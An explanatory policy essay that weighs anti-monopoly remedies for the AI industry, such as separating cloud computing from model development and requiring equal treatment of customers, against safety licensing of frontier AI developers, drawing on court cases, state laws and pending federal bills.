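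The Open Markets Institute rejects public ownership of shares in AI companies, calling government stakes "fundamentally unworkable" in *The Corner Newsletter* (2026), published on November 17. The idea has very different supporters. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) reports that Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist, wants the government to make AI companies hand over half their equity. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* (2026) discusses a similar 50% plan from Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake.

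Lynn's thinking about conflicts of interest suggests one reason to agree. A government that owned half of an AI company would collect half of any monopoly profit, so it would lose money whenever its own antitrust officials won. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) reply in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of public ownership overlook its "civic dividends." A government could use its shareholder votes to demand equal treatment for customers, but a later government could use them to punish its critics, which is the kind of arbitrary power Lynn wants to prevent.

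### What a split could cost

The invented cloud company also shows how a breakup could raise prices. Before the split, it can pass some of its model team's $1 advantage over rivals on to customers by charging $1.50. Afterward, any developer that rents computing at $2 has to charge more than $2 to make a profit. Economists call this double marginalization, because two companies each add a profit margin where one might have settled for a single, smaller one.

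If a utility regulator capped the cloud price at $1.10, separate developers could sell for less than the integrated company's $1.50. But even without a split, the in-house team's advantage would then be only 10 cents. The better price regulation works, the more the case for separation depends on favoritism in service, the part the institute has documented least.

Integration can also improve the technology. Google designs chips and models together, so its engineers can change one to suit the other. Contracts can replace some of that cooperation, as Anthropic's use of Amazon's chips shows, but companies writing a contract have to anticipate problems that colleagues could solve as they arise.

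Finance may be the harder problem. Von Thun and Hanley themselves say an independent AI startup can hardly survive without an outside sponsor. In a securities filing of November 2, 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. This exaggerates the burden because Anthropic's revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, but few investors will back spending on this scale. Cloud companies have a special reason to, because much of the money returns to them as payment for computing. If regulators barred them from investing, developers would need more from other investors and might have to build less.

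The same commitments support Lynn's concern about dependence, because a company that has promised to buy computing for years cannot easily leave a supplier that treats it badly.

The market for models is more open. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. American companies are also turning to Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor among the users, and said the models' attractions included low cost and easy customization. Customers that run such a model themselves do not have to fear that the developer will cut them off. The International Center for Law & Economics also says that startups, not established technology companies, took the early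 lead in generative AI.

This evidence weakens the case for splitting models from applications much more than the case for splitting off the cloud. Open-weight models still need computers to run on, and most businesses rent those from cloud companies. Big suppliers can also extend their reach to open models. *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) cites Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models. If separation is justified anywhere, it is probably between cloud computing and models.

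The legal scholar Jonathan Barnett objected in 2026 that early intervention would have enforcers punish harms that have not occurred. Von Thun and Hanley openly prefer to act early because they think regulators waited too long with search engines and social networks. Merger law already lets governments block deals based on predictions about competition, and Congress can set rules for an industry without accusing anyone of an offense, as it did with the railroads. But the sale of a business is far harder to reverse than an access rule, so Barnett's objection is strongest against an immediate breakup. It is much weaker against blocking the next investment or collecting the records that would show whether cloud companies favor their own models.

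### The Google search case

American courts are reluctant to order breakups even after finding that a company has broken the law. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally monopolized online search. That November, the Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, share search data and stop paying other companies to make its search engine the default. Google might also have had to sell Android if those measures failed. The department also wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, but dropped that demand in March 2025, after Anthropic argued that a forced sale would hurt it, and instead asked for advance notice of future AI investments.

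In September 2025 Mehta refused to order Google to sell Chrome, or to provide for a possible later sale of Android. He said the government had overreached, because Google had not used either product to impose the illegal restraints. He banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine, Chrome and its Gemini assistant, and ordered the data sharing, but let Google keep paying for default placement. He also gave weight to the new competition search engines faced from AI chatbots. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and most of the states in the case appealed the next month.

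Mehta was following the Microsoft case, which Lynn had cited to the Senate as an example of separation. Microsoft was never broken up. A judge ordered a breakup in 2000, but an appeals court threw out the order a year later and asked for clearer proof that the illegal conduct had caused the company's monopoly. The 1984 breakup of the telephone company AT&T is a better precedent for separating layers of an industry, but it came from a settlement.

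A lawsuit to separate Amazon, Microsoft or Google from its cloud business would be harder to win than the search case. The government would have to prove an illegal monopoly in a market that the three companies share and connect it to their ownership of AI models. Their minority stakes in developers would be easier to challenge, because merger law does not require proof of a monopoly. To separate the cloud businesses themselves, Lynn and his colleagues would probably need Congress to write a new commodities clause.

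## How does this approach differ from licensing AI developers for safety?

In September 2023, two months before Lynn and his colleagues published their report, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a licensing regime that would require developers to get government permission before training or releasing certain AI models. Supporters of licensing want to prevent dangerous models from doing harm, regardless of who builds them, while Lynn wants to stop companies from abusing the people who depend on them, even if their models are safe.

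### How a license would work

The framework from Senator Blumenthal's office covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models," with GPT-4 as the example, and companies whose models serve high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. The process would run roughly like this:

1. A company registers with a new, independent oversight body and gives it information about its models.
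2. The company sets up programs to manage risk, test models before deployment, govern its data and report harmful incidents. It cannot hold a license without them.
3. The oversight body can audit the company before deciding on the license.
4. Once a model is in use, the body keeps a public database that includes serious incidents. State attorneys general may share the job of enforcement, and people whom a model harms can sue.

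This outline has no test for which general-purpose models are powerful enough to need a license, and no standard for refusing or revoking one. The Center for AI Policy, in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, wanted Congress to write specific thresholds into the law and let the oversight body adjust them later.

The framework also leaves open whether a company would need a license before training a model or only before releasing it. A license required only for release cannot prevent harm from a model stolen before the developer applies. Daniel Colson, who ran an AI policy institute, counted licenses for both training and release among safety advocates' most important objectives, according to The Fashion Law's *As Governments Focus on AI, U.S. Senators Introduce Bipartisan Framework*.

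In 2025, the two senators proposed a more definite plan, a bill covering any model trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used in training (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). The developer would have to put the model through a government evaluation or pay $1 million for each day it operated without clearance. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $185 million a day, so the fine would hardly deter a leading developer unless the government could also order it to stop.

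### What the law requires now

The three main state laws on developers of the most advanced models do not require a license. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
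| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

Under these laws a developer has to explain how it handles risk and admit when something goes wrong, but it doesn't have to ask permission first.

Federal lawmakers have proposed stronger powers but have not agreed on any. Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The same week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the deadlock partly to President Trump's opposition to regulation. Also that week, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote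 on their AI bill.

Several proposals would let the government stop a model without making every developer apply for a license. A House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Another draft, the Great American AI Act, could override three state laws on advanced developers (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*).

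A power to block is weaker than a licensing requirement because, if officials do nothing, the developer can go ahead instead of having to wait for approval.

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. Democrats will take control of both houses in January. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), this makes strong AI legislation much more likely, though such legislation would still need Trump's signature.

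### Different harms, different powers

*Mapping AI Policy* (2026) suggests sorting AI laws by the harm they address and the actor they target, then asking, among other things, whether they prevent harm or respond to it. Licensing and Lynn's approach have little in common on these points or in what they let the government order.

| | Licensing regime | Lynn's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | A model that causes serious damage through misuse or failure | A company that can favor or punish those who depend on it |
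| Companies covered | Developers of the most capable or riskiest models | Gatekeepers at any AI layer, especially cloud companies |
| When the state acts | Before release, and perhaps before training | Before mergers, and for as long as a company provides an essential service |
| What it can order | Tests, a delay or the withdrawal of a model | Equal terms, published prices or the sale of a business |

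Suppose a developer finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. A licensing agency could keep the model off the market. Lynn's rules would give nobody that power, as long as the developer treated its customers alike. Now suppose a cloud company makes a small developer wait for chips so that it can serve a partner first. If both developers' models were safe, a licensing agency would have no reason to object. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites a similar case, in which a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation found that a large cloud company had given a startup lower priority for leading chips to serve a developer it had partnered with.

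In a 2023 report, Lynn and his co-authors treat rules on the use of AI as necessary but insufficient. They argue, in a passage quoted in the Open Markets Institute's summary, that nobody can fully understand or address AI's harms without confronting the existing monopoly power of companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They would create new laws and institutions only where strictly necessary, because regulators have limited resources. A licensing agency would have to meet that standard, as would the dedicated cloud regulator that Lynn's colleagues proposed in 2025.

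Putting liberty and democracy first also makes it less clear how to handle the most dangerous models. The report's summary mentions security as something that extreme concentration harms, which would not cover the risk from a small, independent company with a dangerous model.

Some of Lynn's allies have been more dismissive of extreme risks from AI. Von Thun warned in October 2023 that AI giants could distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks such as planetary extinction." At an Open Markets Institute event the next month, the columnist Rana Foroohar, the computer scientist Laura Edelson and the law professor Tim Wu urged policymakers not to focus on "Terminator scenarios," according to the institute. Lynn made neither remark, and at the event he spoke on a different panel, about nondiscrimination. The risk of extinction is still disputed, but some of the dangers that licensing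 addresses are no longer far off. By late 2026, at least one developer was restricting access to a model because of what it could do in cybersecurity and biology.

### The king's licenses

Lynn did not discuss licensing AI developers in his Senate testimony or his interview with Hendrix. His history suggests an objection to it, but he has not taken that position himself.

Lynn told Hendrix that King James could crush anyone who crossed him by taking away their licenses. In his testimony, Lynn praised the Statute of Monopolies of 1624 for attacking both the monopolist's arbitrary control of a trade and the king's arbitrary power to grant or cancel a monopoly. Investors could then back new ideas without fearing that someone would seize the business, and merchants could speak more freely. By the same reasoning, an AI company that needed a license from the president's officials might hesitate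 to criticize the president, or to sell a chatbot that did.

Lynn's American example is Wilson and Brandeis, who distrusted Theodore Roosevelt's plans. He quoted a biographer who wrote that they feared those plans "would simply substitute one despotism for another." The biographer was Josh Hawley, who published the book 15 years before he proposed a licensing agency for AI. Lynn expressed the same fear about the present in October 2024, when he told Hendrix that if Trump won, he might take control of X, Facebook and Google and make them work for him.

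But a safety license could differ from King James's monopolies, which he gave to people he liked and which shut out everyone else. It could go to every company that met published conditions, much as a driver's license does, with a right of appeal to a court. That would satisfy Lynn's demand for equal treatment under a known rule. The danger is that vague conditions would let an official find a friend's model safe and a critic's model unsafe.

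Calling the agency independent might not do much to protect it from political control. In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members. A cloud regulator would be just as vulnerable, and it would also have wide discretion if it had to judge how rivals should share scarce computing power. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that many AI governance schemes would entangle business and government and produce "misalignment by design." Anyone who rejects licensing on these grounds has to explain why a utility regulator would be safer.

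### Do licenses protect the leaders?

Licensing could also strengthen the companies Lynn wants to weaken. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, but a startup with $40 million would spend half. Von Thun argued in 2023 that AI rules that ignored monopoly power could, at worst, regulate smaller companies "out of existence."

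A revenue threshold removes much of this problem. New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the same $20 million would be at most 4% of their revenue. The remaining risk is political, because large companies can help write the rules.

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable AI systems, which made many people suspicious. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* treats the industry's change of tone as evidence that its earlier support was opportunistic.

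Campaign funding for the 2026 elections mostly counts against the theory that incumbents want licenses. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to help candidates who favor light regulation. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety rules. If licenses benefited the leading developers so much, more of them would presumably be paying to get them. It seems likelier that most large developers want weak national rules that replace stricter state ones.

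Companies that support regulation also try to shape it. In October 2026 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrode state laws. Transformer found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the election despite their spending, while the pro-safety groups did well.

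### The case for putting safety first

Supporters of licensing can reply that competition makes AI more dangerous. A developer that spends three more months on testing bears all the losses if customers leave, while most of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise have been harmed. A company with five close rivals may be less willing to accept that delay than a monopolist, whose customers have nowhere else to go. OpenAI acknowledged this pressure in April 2025, when it wrote in its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It added that it would announce any such change and check that overall risk did not rise much. This is evidence that the incentive exists, but it doesn't prove that competition has caused a dangerous release.

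A few large developers are also easier to supervise than many small ones. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Inspectors at those three companies could therefore have covered 88% of this market, though they would have missed models that people download and run themselves. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expect the market for the most capable models to tend toward natural monopoly anyway. If they are right, a government might do better to supervise the winners than to keep trying to create more competitors.

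Adding developers can raise the risk of a disaster even if the new ones are as careful as the existing ones. Suppose each has a 2% chance per year of releasing a model that causes a disaster, independently of the others. With three developers, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. With ten, it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

These figures are invented, and the real risks would not be independent or equal. Lynn's worry about fragile supply chains is also a reason to favor more developers, since a flaw in a model that everyone uses does more damage than a flaw in one of ten. Still, the arithmetic shows that safety advocates should worry most about remedies that increase the number of teams building advanced models. Guaranteed access to computing power might do so, while separating Google's cloud from Gemini would not. Neither remedy would require anyone to test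 a model before releasing it.

### Serving everyone and refusing some

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic is in effect running its own small licensing regime, with its customers as the applicants.

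Lynn's rule of equal treatment seems to forbid AI companies from turning away risky customers, but he has left some room for exceptions. In his testimony he endorsed Senator Al Franken's call for large platforms to be neutral toward "lawful information and commerce." Common carriers could also traditionally refuse dangerous cargo. A company could therefore turn away a criminal, but it is less clear whether it could refuse a lawful laboratory whose poor security might let a criminal steal its account.

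Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted a neutrality law for models that is meant to deal with such cases. It would ban "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers, including the developer's own teams and the companies it invests in. A developer could still refuse foreign adversaries and businesses on federal sanctions or security lists. The stated aim of another clause is to allow developers to protect against malicious activity and security incidents, but as worded, it provides that the law does not require them to do so. Congress would need to fix that wording and add a provision for customers who are careless but not malicious.

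A broad safety exception invites abuse, as one of the pair's own examples suggests. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access that Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, had to its Claude models, with less than a week's notice. Reports had said that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Anthropic also sold a competing product, Claude Code. The company gave commercial reasons and didn't mention safety, but if the law had a loose safety exception, a company in its position would have a strong incentive to cite safety instead.

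A neutral exception would therefore need published criteria that apply equally to rivals, partners and the developer's own staff. Ramzanali and Rajan already propose requiring developers to publish their policies on denying service. A rejected applicant should also get reasons and a quick appeal to someone outside the company, who could check whether a similar business had been accepted.

That would settle most disputes over favoritism, but not honest disagreements about danger. Some criteria would have to stay secret because publishing them would help attackers. Wrongly accepting a customer could also lead to deaths, which is far worse than the lost contract that may follow a wrongful refusal. For models like Mythos, it makes sense to let a refusal stand during the appeal. For ordinary models, the presumption should favor the customer, whose business might not survive the wait.

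### Using both

A government could adopt Lynn's program and also license dangerous models. Von Thun argued that AI regulation would work better alongside action against monopolies, because companies would have less power to evade or distort it. In December 2023 the Tech Oversight Project (2023), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, asked the White House to explore adding structural separation and nondiscrimination to its executive order on AI safety. The Open Markets Institute now also wants liability and transparency rules, according to its *Envisioning and governing AI in the public interest*, and the Blumenthal-Hawley framework includes both.

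Each approach could make up for a weakness in the other. Rival developers that agreed to delay a risky release might break antitrust law, which normally bars competitors from agreeing to hold back products. A licensing agency could lawfully impose the same delay on all of them. Competition, in turn, would make a license easier to revoke. If one developer supplied 40% of the country's businesses, officials would hesitate to shut down its model, but they could act sooner if customers could switch quickly.

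The cloud is the natural place to combine the two approaches. A cloud utility could serve every developer on equal terms but require a license for the largest training runs, as a railroad carries any shipper's chemicals if they meet the safety rules. Congress would then have to decide whether one agency should oversee both access and licensing. A single regulator could avoid contradictory orders, but it would control who gets computing power and who may release a model, which comes close to the power to "make and unmake" that Lynn attributes to King James. The history Lynn recounts is a reason to prefer two agencies, with courts able to overrule both.
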